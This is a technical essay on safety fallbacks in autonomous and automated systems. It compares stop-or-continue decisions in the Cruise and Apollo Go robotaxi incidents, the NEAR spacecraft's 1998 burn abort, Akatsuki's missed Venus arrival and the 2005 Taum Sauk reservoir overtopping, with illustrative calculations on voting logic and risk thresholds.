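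Cruise filed a recall of 950 driverless vehicles on 7 November 2023. According to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, Cruise described the defect as the collision detection system potentially making a car try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". Cruise wrote that this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path, and that the car in the 2 October crash would have stayed where it was with the new software. Cruise already knew the details of that crash when it wrote the update, so its claim does not show how well the software would recognise other unusual collisions.

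### How far to trust the Cruise investigation

Most of the public detail about the crash comes from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the 109-page main report, which is largely about what Cruise's staff knew and what they told regulators. Exponent wrote a partly redacted 86-page technical analysis. Neither document covers the company's wider safety engineering practices, so they explain how the software came to pull the car over but not why Cruise's development process failed to catch the problem.

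Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who questioned how Waymo's cars should be classified, also raised a conflict of interest. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors's. This is a good reason to be careful with how the report divides blame between the two companies, but it matters less for the sequence of the crash. Exponent's account reflects badly on Cruise's software and agrees with the recall filing, although both rely on Cruise's own data.

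In its early communications with some regulators, Cruise reported that the car had stopped after hitting the woman but did not mention the dragging, according to documents that Bloomberg News reviewed and Fortune cites. The state suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise acknowledges that this omission was part of the reason. Leaving out the dragging made the car's response look safe, because the harm that Cruise could have prevented happened when the car moved again after its first stop.

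### Stopping in place against pulling over

Both companies had decided in advance how their cars would respond to a given type of event. Cruise's car was set to pull over after a side collision, and Apollo Go's cars, if the press accounts are right, were set to stop when they lost their connection. But whether it was safe to move depended on what was under the Cruise car and what was coming up behind the Apollo Go cars, not on the type of event.

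The Cruise car had inaccurate information about its surroundings, partly because of the collision. The Wuhan cars may well have had accurate information. If they lost only their connection, their sensors would still have detected the traffic, but a stop-in-place rule would not have used that information. Such a rule also depends on somebody quickly seeing the stopped car and moving it, which is much less likely when the link to the operator has just gone down. The cars may also have lost traffic or map data from the cloud that they needed to keep driving, but Baidu has not said so.

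The two situations call for different defaults, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a car standing in a live lane until help arrives has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious injury, and driving off with a person underneath is certain to cause one. If we ignore the smaller risk of the pull-over itself, the car should stay put whenever the chance that somebody is underneath exceeds 1 in 1,000.

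After an impact in a place where a pedestrian has just disappeared from view, the chance that somebody is under the car is far higher than the 0.1% threshold, so the car should stay where it is until it has good evidence that nobody is there. Concluding that it was a side collision isn't enough, even if that conclusion is right 99% of the time, because a 1% chance of error is ten times the threshold. After a lost connection with no impact, the chance that somebody is under the car is close to zero, and the car should clear the lane if its sensors and steering still work.

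The size of the fleet strengthens the case for clearing the lane. A 1 in 1,000 risk of serious injury might be tolerable for one broken-down car. If 100 cars take that risk on the same evening, and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious injury is almost 10%. On these assumptions, Wuhan would most likely have had no serious injuries anyway, so their absence wouldn't show that the rule was safe.

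### What *When Stopping Fails* found

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses publicly documented incidents to argue that coming to a stop is not the same as being safe. Its table lists 11 entries from 2022 to 2026 and attributes each to a weakness in perception, planning or control.

A smaller incident resembling Wuhan's happened in 2023, when about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the travel lanes of San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi stopped near the scene of a shooting in which three people died and 14 went to hospital. It obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders moved the robotaxi by hand. Tandon and colleagues conclude that such fallbacks can reduce the risk to the vehicle while neglecting the people who have to work or drive around it.

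In another entry from Austin, several robotaxis pulled over during severe weather in 2024, as designed, but stopped where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. A rule to leave the lane therefore needs some standard for where the car may stop, or the car may just block traffic somewhere else.

The table shows that these failures happen, but not how often. Five of its 11 entries come from a single hearing covered by the news outlet CalMatters, and it doesn't count the stops that caused no trouble. Although its title describes the entries as stopping incidents, by my count the failure in four of them, including the Cruise dragging, was that a vehicle moved when it should not have. Elsewhere, the survey describes a pedestrian pinned under a car's tyre and says the car's sudden stop made things worse. If that passage refers to the Cruise crash, it is mistaken, because the car made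 things worse by dragging the pedestrian.

Tandon and colleagues want cars to interact better with people, for example by recognising a police officer's gestures, following spoken instructions and accepting remote guidance. A car that could take instructions from an officer beside it would have been useful in Wuhan, where police rescued passengers. Remote guidance would probably have helped much less, because it depends on the link that is thought to have failed.

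### Remote help only where the car can manage without it

Because of that dependence on the link, Brettin and colleagues propose that a remotely guided car should drive only where it could stop adequately by itself, however good the signal is. Companies currently decide where remote operation is acceptable mainly by looking at network performance. Brettin and colleagues argue that a reliable enough connection is almost impossible to guarantee, so a safety case should not rest on one.

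This moves the burden of proof from the network, which the company usually doesn't control, to the vehicle, which it can test. (One of the four researchers works for Vay, a company that develops remote driving, so they are hardly opposed to the technology. Vay would also benefit from a route to approval that didn't require a perfect network.)

Brettin and colleagues note that, under SAE's standard, a lost link during remote driving is not a case for the usual fallback. The standard refers instead to a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in the lane, which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition. A remotely driven car may therefore stop in traffic as designed without anyone having shown that the result is acceptably safe. The Apollo Go cars were driving themselves, so this clause may not cover them, but the result on the road was much the same.

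The proposal would have kept the cars off Wuhan's elevated ring roads unless they could leave the traffic lanes, or at least stop acceptably, with the connection cut. This would not have been easy to satisfy, because a car might have to drive some distance to an exit while its operator could neither see it nor help it. But self-driving cars already drive that distance on ordinary trips, and a company that doesn't trust its cars to do so alone has a reason to keep them off that road.

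The proposal would have done less to prevent the Cruise dragging, because that car needed no remote help to pull over. It appears to have taken its surroundings into account, as Brettin and colleagues require, but it relied on false information. Their proposed dedicated onboard system could have helped if it had assessed the collision independently. If it had relied on the main software's label, "side collision", it would also have pulled the car over.

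### The case for stopping

Stopping still prevents many crashes. Tandon and colleagues themselves describe it as effective in reducing immediate crash risk. A car that isn't moving can't run into anyone, and a car whose sensors are failing can't be relied on to change lanes. When a stop prevents a collision, there is usually nothing to report, so a survey of published incidents will mostly contain stops that went wrong.

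According to FintecDaily, an industry insider quoted by The Paper defended the Wuhan cars, suggesting that a safety self-check had probably triggered a deliberate stop. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, as reported by 김 (2026) in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, argued that a safe stop may be the right response for an individual car but become a new hazard when dozens of cars do it together. I think this is mostly right, though an elevated expressway was a bad place for even one car to stop.

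Of these incidents, the Cruise crash is the best evidence for stopping. The car stopped at first, and the recall was meant to make it stay stopped. The crash also shows that a mistaken move can injure someone within seconds, while there is often time to correct a mistaken stop. A car that can't identify the cause of an impact, or can't rely on its sensors, should therefore stay where it is and call for help.

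A lost connection is a weaker reason to stop, because it provides no information about the car's brakes, its cameras or the road ahead. It also means that help will probably take longer to arrive, which is a reason for the car to wait outside a traffic lane. Testing cars one at a time could easily miss this delay. If engineers cut the link to a single test car, they would see it come to a controlled stop and could send someone to collect it within minutes. They would need to cut off a whole fleet, at least in simulation, to find out how long the last passenger would wait for help.

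## The NEAR spacecraft, 1998: an aborted engine burn and 27 hours of silence

Halting and waiting for help usually works better for a spacecraft far from Earth than for a robotaxi, because the spacecraft has no traffic behind it. On 20 December 1998, software on the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous spacecraft (NEAR) misclassified a normal jolt as a fault and shut down the main engine. That mistake alone would probably have delayed the mission by a few days or weeks. But the commands that should have made the spacecraft safe afterwards contained an error, which delayed the mission by 13 months and very nearly ended it.

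The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built and operated NEAR for NASA. The spacecraft left Earth in February 1996 to orbit Eros, an asteroid about 33 km long.

### How safe mode works

A spacecraft's usual fallback is safe mode, in which the onboard computers drop the current task, switch off nonessential equipment, turn the solar panels towards the Sun, point an antenna at Earth and wait for instructions.

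A spacecraft in safe mode keeps coasting along its orbit, which is harmless as long as it has power and nothing is in its path. The mission often loses little by waiting. In early February 2000, shortly before NEAR's second attempt to reach Eros, false gyroscope readings put it into safe mode. *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance* (Santo, 2002) reports that the team recovered quickly and the spacecraft still arrived on time.

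Distance makes this kind of fallback necessary. On the day of the failed burn, a radio signal took 20 minutes and 42 seconds to travel between NEAR and Earth, so a report and its reply would have spent over 41 minutes in transit. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998*, the review board's final report (Hoffman, Ebert et al., 1999), estimates that with the panels turned away from the Sun, the battery could reach its automatic shutdown level after as little as nine minutes, too soon for anyone on Earth to help.

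In February 1997 NEAR worked for ten days without commands because it was passing behind the Sun. Some satellites treat a long silence from the ground as an anomaly in itself. *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) lists the rules of an Earth-observing satellite that tries to contact the ground if it has received no command for five days.

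NEAR had more than one safe mode, and the more basic ones needed less information (Strikwerda, Ray and Haley, *The NEAR Guidance and Control System*). In "Earth-safe" mode, the solar panels faced the Sun and the spacecraft rolled until its fan-shaped radio beam covered Earth. To do this, the computers had to work out Earth's position from stored orbits and the time. In "Sun-safe-rotate" mode, the spacecraft turned about the line to the Sun once every three hours, so that the beam swept past Earth. If even the stored position of the Sun seemed wrong, a simpler backup computer took over and steered by the Sun sensors alone.

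The lower mode, Sun-safe, was useful again in February 1999, when one of NEAR's computers restarted for unknown reasons. The operators had not updated the orbit stored in permanent memory, so the spacecraft pointed in the wrong direction in Earth-safe mode and soon dropped to Sun-safe mode. It used no fuel and lost no data.

### A jolt mistaken for a fault

The burn on 20 December should have lasted 15 minutes and changed NEAR's speed by 650 metres per second so that it could catch up with Eros. Small thrusters fired for about three minutes to settle the liquid in the tanks. Then the main engine lit, and the software stopped it within a fraction of a second.

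The software checked for sideways acceleration, which could mean the engine was pushing in the wrong direction. It averaged four readings, covering 40 milliseconds, and aborted the burn if the average exceeded 0.10 m/s². The jolt at ignition probably exceeded 0.15 m/s². The engine was working normally and always started abruptly. It sat in a separate module fixed to the base of the spacecraft, and the structure flexed enough at ignition to shake the accelerometers.

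The team had seen this jolt in data from the engine's only previous firing, in July 1997, but it had stayed below the limit. Santo, NEAR's system engineer, writes that nobody could explain it, so the team attributed it to measurement error. He calls it "merely luck" that the first burn did not abort too, and points out that the spacecraft was 10% heavier then. The extra weight can't fully explain the difference, because a push that accelerates the spacecraft at 0.15 m/s² would still accelerate one 10% heavier at about 0.14 m/s², well above the limit. The jolt itself was probably weaker the first time.

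Waiting a little longer before aborting would have done almost no harm. A sideways acceleration of 0.15 m/s² lasting one second changes the velocity by 0.15 m/s, which is tiny in a burn of 650 m/s. A push that set the spacecraft spinning would be more urgent, but the gyroscopes measure rotation separately. The board concluded that the software should have ignored the accelerometers during start-up, or at least filtered their readings more heavily or used a higher limit. The limit was stored in a table rather than in the code, and the board recommended that such values get the same review and testing as code.

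The opposite error can be just as damaging. In 2005, a reservoir at Taum Sauk overflowed because a sensor read too low.

### The missing command

NEAR could turn itself with reaction wheels or thrusters. The reaction wheels were motor-driven flywheels, and speeding one up in one direction turned the spacecraft slowly in the other. The thrusters turned it with much more force but used fuel. They steered the spacecraft during a burn, and afterwards a command had to switch steering back to the wheels. The script that ran after an aborted burn lacked this command.

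NEAR had to turn 19 degrees from its burn position to face the Sun. The thrusters were still controlling its orientation, so they started the turn and set the spacecraft rotating at about one degree per second. The script cut their power 24 seconds after the abort, as intended. The wheels then took over by default but could not stop the rotation in time, and the panels swung past the Sun. Contact ended 37 seconds after the abort.

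The spacecraft now had too much angular momentum, so its software prepared a "momentum dump", in which thrusters fire to remove the excess from the wheels and the body. The thrusters needed 30 minutes to warm up, but a separate error stretched this to 37. The software recorded a wheel at top speed as standing still, treated the problem as resolved, and later started the warm-up again.

The first dump lasted nearly five minutes, during which the panels drifted off the Sun. When it ended, the thrusters stayed powered for a few more seconds. Because of the missing command, they were still controlling the spacecraft's pointing, so they fired to turn the panels back toward the Sun. This added so much momentum to the spacecraft that a second dump began immediately.

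The second dump exceeded its 300-second limit, so a protective rule switched control to a backup unit. Starting the backup restored the default settings, including steering by wheels. NEAR had therefore corrected the original error by itself about 48 minutes after the abort, and it should have recovered soon afterwards.

The spacecraft kept dumping momentum instead. The protective rule switched between the two units every 300 seconds. After five switches, another rule stopped the switching, presumably to keep it from going on forever. But switching was also the only way the system enforced the time limit on dumps, so from then on they could run for as long as the software commanded. One lasted over 1,000 seconds. The board thinks most of the fuel loss happened in this period.

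NEAR made 15 dumps and used 29 kg of fuel before it stopped. Dunham, McAdams and Farquhar write in *NEAR Mission Design* that losing another 15 kg would have ended all hope of reaching Eros. Engineers had added 5 kg of that margin just before launch, when the spacecraft turned out lighter than its limit.

The dumps also drained the battery, because the software did not keep the spacecraft facing the Sun during each one. At 59 minutes the voltage fell low enough to trigger a shutdown of less essential equipment. This switched off the data recorder, which needed power to retain its memory, so the detailed record of what had happened was erased.

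### Getting back in touch

Most of the 27 hours of silence was deliberate. The last dump ended less than nine hours after the abort, but the low-voltage shutdown had also turned off the transmitter for 24 hours to let the battery charge. Contact resumed about an hour and a half after that period ended, which is consistent with a radio beam that passed Earth only once every three hours.

The long shutdown protected the battery but disrupted the schedule. NEAR already carried the commands for a second attempt at the burn the following day, in case the team could correct a problem within 24 hours. But the transmitter was off for that long, so the team could not even find out what the problem was.

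At 8 pm Eastern time on 21 December, a tracking station in Canberra picked up the signal from the spacecraft, which was in Sun-safe-rotate mode. Controllers could not reply immediately, because the spacecraft would turn about 80 degrees during the 41-minute round trip and its antenna would no longer face Earth. They timed a command to arrive when the antenna faced Earth again and stop the rotation there.

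The lowest safe mode restored contact because it needed little more than working Sun sensors and enough control to keep the panels pointed at the Sun while the spacecraft turned. It did not depend on the stored orbit, the clock or the direction of Earth. It is less clear how NEAR regained control of its pointing after eight hours.

### What 128 simulations could not explain

Because the recorder was empty, investigators spent about six weeks piecing the timeline together from fragments in the processors' memories. Over seven months, they ran 128 simulations with replicas of the flight computers and the actual flight software. The simulations matched roughly the first 47 minutes reasonably well, but after that the simulated spacecraft always recovered quickly unless the investigators added another fault.

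The best clue was that controllers found all three gyroscopes in a coarse, noisy mode normally entered only when the spacecraft spins faster than about 11 degrees per second. The simulated spacecraft never spun that fast unless the investigators added an extra fault. When they forced the gyroscopes into this mode, they could reproduce the repeated dumps, but only with 7 to 10 times as much noise as they had measured in flight. The simulated dumps also went on until someone turned the noise down, whereas the real ones paused twice, for one and a half hours and for more than two hours, and then stopped for good.

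Fuel sloshing in half-full tanks may have made the dumps less efficient. A code inspection found 17 software errors. Several could have prolonged the trouble, but none accounted for it. The board found no evidence of a hardware fault.

An unexplained recovery is weak evidence that a fallback will work next time. The board wrote that the mission could not survive a repeat. It asked for a new abort script and a new response to excessive thruster use, and it criticised the safe modes as too complex, with too many handovers between computers. For later spacecraft, it recommended a recorder that either keeps its data without power or is the last equipment to lose power.

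### Only the successful burn was rehearsed

The team had run the burn commands on the simulator before the event but had never simulated an aborted burn. When investigators did so afterwards, the missing command had disastrous effects in every run. The NASA Office of Logic Design's *NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of 1998* (2004) understates this omission when it describes the script as "not fully tested".

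The 1997 version of the script contained the command, but the board could not establish when or why it disappeared. Between the two burns, the operators adopted a new scripting tool and transferred some old scripts to it by hand. The command could plausibly have been lost in that transfer, though the board does not claim that it was.

Several checks could have caught the error. The last internal review, on 7 December, did not include the spacecraft's system engineer, although the operators had once required that engineer's signature on critical scripts. The hardware simulator could have revealed the problem, but it was hard to use and often gave strange results, which people had learned to ignore because the simulator itself caused most of them. A second, software-only simulator could not have revealed it because it left out the onboard protective rules. Engineers had tested those rules before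 launch, including for aborted burns, but with earlier versions of the control software.

The project had returned $3.6 million of unspent money to NASA. The board thought some of it might have been better spent on the simulator and on repeating the tests after software changes.

According to the board, NEAR's onboard protection "performed every action it was designed to perform", so testing whether each rule fired correctly would not have been enough. Engineers would also have needed to run the whole sequence from the abort onwards and check what state it left the spacecraft in.

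The board also judged that, without the script error, NEAR could probably have recovered in time for one of the backup burns and gone into orbit in January 1999 as planned. On that view, the tight limit caused the abort, but the faulty fallback script caused nearly all of the delay. A limit that trips unnecessarily does much less harm when the fallback state is safe.

The team raised the acceleration limit and fired the engine again on 3 January 1999. The 24-minute burn worked. During burns only, the engineers also lowered the momentum level at which a dump starts immediately, so that an abort would not lead to another half-hour wait. NEAR went into orbit around Eros on 14 February 2000, 13 months late, and landed on it a year later.

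### When the burn cannot wait

NEAR got a second chance because it was passing Eros at just under a kilometre per second, so a large burn two weeks later could still cancel most of that speed. It also had spare fuel, and the mission designers had prepared contingency plans. A spacecraft arriving at a planet usually has one chance to brake. If its engine stops early, it flies past the planet, and waiting in safe mode won't give it another chance.

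Hayden and Tumer use the term "critical event" for a step that must succeed for the mission to meet its goals. They call it "hard" if failure is irreversible and "soft" if recovery may be possible. A rule to halt on any anomaly suits ordinary cruising and many soft events, but it can be wrong for a hard event.

Let *r* be the chance that an alarm is real, *d* the chance that carrying on through a real fault destroys the mission, and *h* the chance that halting destroys it. Carrying on is better when *r* × *d* is less than *h*. With invented values of 30% for *r* and 80% for *d*, carrying on has a 24% chance of ending the mission. The engine should stop if the team can repeat the burn next week and *h* is 2%, but it should keep firing if the planet will be out of reach by then and *h* is 90%. The value of *h* must include the chance that the fallback itself goes wrong. NEAR's team had no reason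 to think that chance was large, because nobody had tested the fallback.

Mars Polar Lander had to keep its engine running until it landed. As its landing legs unfolded, a sensor falsely indicated that the lander had touched down, and the software cut the engine about 40 metres above the ground. Hayden and Tumer point out that checking the signal against the altimeter, or against the fact that the legs were still unfolding, could have prevented this. Stopping the engine at that height was irreversible, so the software needed more evidence than one sensor's reading.

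Strict checks do more good before a step that can't be undone. An alarm just before ignition may only delay the burn, but the same alarm a minute into the burn may make the spacecraft miss the planet. For the period after ignition, designers can widen the limits, have the system ignore expected disturbances, or have it retry with a backup before it gives up.

The Space Shuttle's rules for docking with the International Space Station, described by Hayden and Tumer, worked this way. Once the two craft had made contact, the station had to stop controlling its own orientation. If it had not done so after 20 seconds, the crew or the ground tried a backup command, and if it still had not after 65 seconds, the crew opened the latches and aborted. If a required sensor failed but might come back, the Shuttle backed away and tried again. If the sensor could not be restored, the approach could continue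 on a "best effort" basis, because backing away was worthwhile only if it gave the crew a chance of returning with better information.

### Akatsuki at Venus

Japan's Akatsuki spacecraft shows how serious a missed arrival can be. It reached Venus on 7 December 2010 and began a braking burn that should have lasted 12 minutes, but the engine stopped after 158 seconds. The spacecraft needed a burn of at least 9 minutes and 20 seconds to enter orbit, according to a news report relayed in The Planetary Society's *Akatsuki update, a day after the failure to enter orbit*.

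This time the fault was real. Nakamura (2011), in *Return to Venus of AKATSUKI*, traces it to a valve that let too little helium through to the fuel tank. Helium pressure pushes the fuel into the engine, so the fuel flow fell while the oxidiser kept flowing normally. Lorenz, in *Back from the brink*, reconstructs the rest from the recorded data. The mixture burned hotter until, at 152 seconds, part of the ceramic nozzle broke off. The remaining thrust was partly sideways and set the spacecraft spinning at about 12 degrees per second. Fault protection then shut the engine down.

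Akatsuki would have missed its orbit even without the shutdown, because its engine was already broken. A later test firing produced only about a tenth of the normal thrust. At that level, the 402 seconds of full thrust that Akatsuki still needed would have taken more than an hour, even if the spacecraft could have held its direction. The value of *h* therefore hardly mattered by then.

Akatsuki went into safe mode and ended up orbiting the Sun. Universe Today reported that radio contact was possible for only 40 seconds at a time as the spacecraft slowly turned. It took five years to get back to Venus, on a path that brought it closer to the Sun than its designers had planned for, with sunlight about a third stronger at the closest point. The main engine was useless, so controllers dumped the oxidiser to save weight and relied on the small thrusters, which put Akatsuki into orbit around Venus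 in December 2015. The orbit was much longer than intended. JAXA's *Akatsuki returns to Venus* gives its farthest point after adjustments as about 360,000 km from the planet, compared with 80,000 km in the original plan.

Akatsuki's fuel pressure fell throughout the burn and slowly recovered after the engine stopped. Engineers later considered firing the engine in short bursts, until they found that the nozzle was gone. If the software had stopped the burn when the pressure first dropped too far, Akatsuki would still have missed Venus, but it might have kept a working engine for the next attempt.

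A rule that kept the engine running through any loss of thrust would have ruled this out. During an arrival burn, a weak engine can sometimes compensate by firing for longer, but one that is also running short of fuel may be about to destroy itself, and thrust alone does not distinguish the two cases. Akatsuki's pressure readings did, but the spacecraft was behind Venus and out of contact when the nozzle broke, so its software would have had to act on them without help from the ground.

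## Taum Sauk, 2005: an unattended reservoir filled past its rim

Akatsuki's pressure readings correctly showed a fault. At Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri, the level sensors were wrong by about four feet on the morning of 14 December 2005, but their readings stayed within the permitted range. The pumps kept filling the mountaintop reservoir until water ran over the wall and the dam gave way.

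Taum Sauk is a pumped-storage plant. It pumps water from a lower reservoir to an upper one at night, when the grid has spare electricity, and generates power during the day by letting the water run back down through the same machines. The upper reservoir held about 4,350 acre-feet (5.4 million cubic metres) behind a ring-shaped bank of rock with a ten-foot concrete wall on top.

The reservoir had no spillway. Only the pumps and the rain could fill it, so the designers relied on automatic level controls to shut off the pumps, according to the *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses such plants. An operator at the Osage power plant, elsewhere in Missouri, started and stopped the pumps over a microwave link, on instructions from St Louis.

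### Sensors that came loose

Three pressure sensors near the bottom of the reservoir measured the water level. Each responded to the depth of water above it, so a sensor that was lifted by a foot would read a foot too low.

In autumn 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir to stop leaks and replaced its level instruments. Bolts would have pierced the new liner, so the installers tied the sensor pipes to two steel cables anchored only at the top and bottom. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), the report of an independent panel appointed by FERC, concludes that the flow from the pumps probably moved the pipes. As the pipes bowed sideways, they pulled the sensors upwards.

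On 25 September 2005, workers saw waves from the remnants of Hurricane Rita pouring over the wall. Two days later, in calm weather, the plant superintendent found the water about four inches from the top of the wall, although the sensors showed the normal full level, which should have been a foot below the top. One sensor's reading differed from the other two by a foot. Staff removed that sensor from the average and added 0.4 feet to the result.

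An internal email says that the sensor that disagreed with the other two was reading high. If so, it read about 1,596.7 feet above sea level, almost exactly the true level, and staff had discarded the only correct sensor of the three. But the email also says that the average went up when they removed it, which would mean it had been reading low. In either case, the agreement between the other two was poor evidence that they were right, because all three sensors hung in the same loose pipe.

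In early October, staff found the pipes bent and their fasteners broken. They lowered the automatic cut-off from 1,596 to 1,594 feet "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", according to another email. The permanent repair needed a diver, but AmerenUE had trouble booking one and postponed the work until spring 2006. In the meantime, staff checked the level by eye once a week. FERC learned of all this only after the dam failed.

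The sensor pipes kept moving, and the error grew beyond the two-foot correction. On the morning of 13 December, a separate gauge in the penstock, the pipe that carries water between the reservoir and the powerhouse, read 4.2 feet higher than the sensors. With an error of that size, water would reach the lowest part of the wall when the sensors showed about 1,592.8 feet, below the cut-off at 1,594.

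The plant's old winter routine would have left enough room for the error. Until 2004, AmerenUE kept the reservoir's maximum level about seven feet lower in winter because water leaking through the wall froze on top of the bank. The liner stopped the leaks, so the company dropped the routine and lost the large safety margin it had also provided.

### The night of 13 December

At 11:20 pm, with both pumps running, the indicated level dropped by 1.5 feet within a minute. Over the next 20 minutes the pumps should have raised the water by about three feet, but the reading ended only 1.15 feet above its value before the drop.

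The first pump stopped automatically at about 4:40 am. Hendron and colleagues estimate that the water reached the lowest part of the wall at about 5:07. At 5:15 the Osage operator stopped the second pump by hand, but only because staff in St Louis wanted it off just before the automatic cut-off. The dam broke at about the same time.

The reservoir released about 4,300 acre-feet in roughly 25 minutes, through a gap 656 feet wide at the top. The flood destroyed the home of the superintendent of Johnson's Shut-Ins State Park and swept away the family of five, including a seven-month-old baby. All five survived, although the three children were in critical condition at first. The water stranded drivers on the roofs of their vehicles, wrecked the park's campground and stripped about 270 acres of forest. Nobody died, largely because few people visit the park before dawn in December. AmerenUE paid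 $40 million for the clean-up, according to Courthouse News.

The Osage operator first logged abnormal readings at 5:38, when the reservoir was almost empty. Three minutes later a motorist reported water on the highway. The emergency dispatcher asked whether this was part of the plant's annual drill, which was due that day.

### Why nothing triggered a fallback

An operator was available throughout the night and could have stopped the pumps remotely. But the operator and the control software relied on the same water-level reading, which stayed below the cut-off. Given that reading, continuing to pump was correct. Like the Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes, the controller had not detected an anomaly, so nothing prompted it to halt or ask for help.

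The operators also had a graph of the level over time. All but one told the panel that they had never seen anything unusual on it. The other operator had seen the level "freeze up momentarily" once or twice, until someone reset it. A frozen reading could have been a display fault, or it could have meant that the sensors were rising with the water.

### Why the backup probes did not stop the pumps

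Taum Sauk also had two high-level probes that were supposed to stop the pumps if the ordinary control failed. Each probe completed an electrical circuit when water touched it. Both probes worked when tested after the breach, and the investigators' measurements show why they had not helped.

| | Height relative to the lowest point of the wall |
| --- | --- |
| Normal full level in 2005 | 12 inches below |
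| Probes as first installed | 12 and 9½ inches below |
| Lower probe on 14 December | 5 inches above |
| Top of the wall where the dam broke | 5 to 6 inches above |
| Upper probe on 14 December | 8 inches above |
| Highest water, by various estimates | 5 to 10 inches above |

The lower probe was first set at the reservoir's normal full level, so false trips were almost inevitable. It stopped a pump on 30 November 2004, within about two weeks of the reservoir's return to service. The limit was too tight, like the one NEAR's engineers had set, which a normal jolt tripped. AmerenUE's staff and contractors then loosened it in three ways.

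They raised the probes, but nobody could later say when or why the probes reached their final height. An email from October 2005 suggests the reason was to keep waves from causing "nuisance trips". It gives the probes' positions as seven and four inches below the top of the wall. That was correct for the wall beside the probes, but the bank had settled unevenly, and the wall was a foot lower elsewhere.

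A contractor added a delay so that a probe had to stay wet for 60 seconds before its signal counted. With one pump running, the water rose only about three-quarters of an inch in that time. But the timer restarted whenever the probe was dry, even for an instant, so waves could delay the trip for much longer. FERC's investigators thought ten seconds would have been better. Four unexplained alarms from the upper probe between July and November 2005 lasted from one to nine seconds, so a ten-second delay would have filtered out all of them.

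In February 2005 the contractor also changed the logic to require both probes to be wet instead of either one. On the night of the breach, the water probably reached the lower probe but not the upper one.

Setting the probes too high was the decisive mistake. At their original heights, they should have stopped the last pump when the water was about nine inches below the lowest part of the wall, even with the delay and the new logic. The old logic, with the probes at their final heights, would have stopped the pump only after water was going over the wall. Stopping it then might still have saved the dam, because the section that broke was about level with the lower probe, but neither investigation reached that conclusion.

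Ameren, the parent company, said its own investigation found that everyone involved was "well-intentioned". That is easy to believe, because a false trip was an immediate nuisance, while the loss of protection had no visible effect until the reservoir overfilled.

### Missed trips and false trips

Engineers call a rule for combining sensors voting logic. In one-out-of-two voting, either sensor can trigger the shutdown. In two-out-of-two voting, both must agree.

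Suppose, with made-up numbers, that on any night each probe has a 2% chance of failing to respond to high water and a 1% chance of giving a false signal, and that the probes fail independently. One-out-of-two voting misses high water only if both probes fail to respond, a chance of 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Two-out-of-two voting misses it if either fails to respond, a chance of 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%. Two-out-of-two voting causes fewer false trips, because both probes must give a false signal, a chance of 0.01%, compared with about 2% for one-out-of-two voting.

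To compare costs, suppose also that the plant pumps every night, a false trip costs 20,000, the ordinary control fails once in 20 years, and a flood costs 100 million.

| Voting | Chance of missing high water | False trips | Expected yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single probe | 2% | 3.7 a year | 173,000 |
| One out of two | 0.04% | 7.3 a year | 147,000 |
| Two out of two | 4% | one in 27 years | 199,000 |
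| Two out of three | 0.12% | one in 9 years | 8,000 |

Two-out-of-two voting nearly eliminates false trips, but here it costs more than using one probe. With two probes, one-out-of-two voting is better only if a flood costs more than about 74 million. A third probe avoids most of the trade-off because one faulty probe cannot cause or prevent a trip.

The right choice therefore depends on the harm a missed trip would do. Another pair of probes near the bottom of Taum Sauk's reservoir stopped the generators before the water ran too low. Low water could draw air into the intake or drain the reservoir, but it would not flood a state park, so two-out-of-two voting was easier to justify there. AmerenUE believes the contractor changed that pair to prevent false trips. The contractor couldn't remember why he had changed the upper pair as well, but guessed it was to make the two ends match.

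The table understates the risk from failures with a common cause. If there is a 0.5% chance that one mistake disables every probe, any voting scheme will miss at least 0.5% of overfills. At Taum Sauk, both probes were above the lowest part of the wall, so no way of combining their signals could have stopped the pumps before water went over. Their false signals were not independent either, because one wave could wet both.

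A wider gap between the normal full level and the top of the wall reduces both kinds of error. The twelve inches at Taum Sauk had to leave room for waves, the trip level and sensor error of up to seven inches. Keeping the true level two feet lower would have reduced the stored water by only about 2.5%.

### Checks that needed no person

The control system had enough data to detect the fault. It recorded how fast the level was changing and which pumps were running, but FERC's investigators found that it raised no alarm when the two did not match. With both pumps on, the water normally took 5.5 to 8 minutes to rise one foot, depending on the level. A simple rule could have raised an alarm whenever the reading rose at less than half the expected rate over 20 minutes.

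That rule would have triggered an alarm on 11 December, when 20 minutes of pumping raised the reading by 0.17 feet instead of nearly three, and again by 11:40 pm on 13 December, more than five and a half hours before the breach. Stopping the pumps then would have been safe, because the water was still nearly 50 feet below the rim. The plant would have lost only some of the next day's generation.

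A rate check can detect that a sensor is slipping only while it is moving. Once the sensor settles in the wrong place, its reading rises at the correct rate but is off by a constant amount. Adding up the water pumped during the night can reveal this error. If the pumping rate is uncertain by 5%, the calculated rise for a 50-foot fill is uncertain by 2.5 feet. That is precise enough to trigger an alarm at a four-foot discrepancy, but not to decide when to stop the pumps a foot below the rim.

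The penstock gauge allowed a more direct check on the reservoir sensors. It was unreliable while water was moving through the pipe, and its difference from the sensors drifted with the seasons, so a tight limit would have caused false alarms in summer. But the plant could have compared the two readings before each pumping run and blocked pumping if they differed by, say, two feet in winter. The 4.2-foot difference on the morning of 13 December would then have prevented that night's pumping. Staff had responded to an earlier mismatch by removing a sensor, which let the plant keep running without anyone knowing which reading was right.

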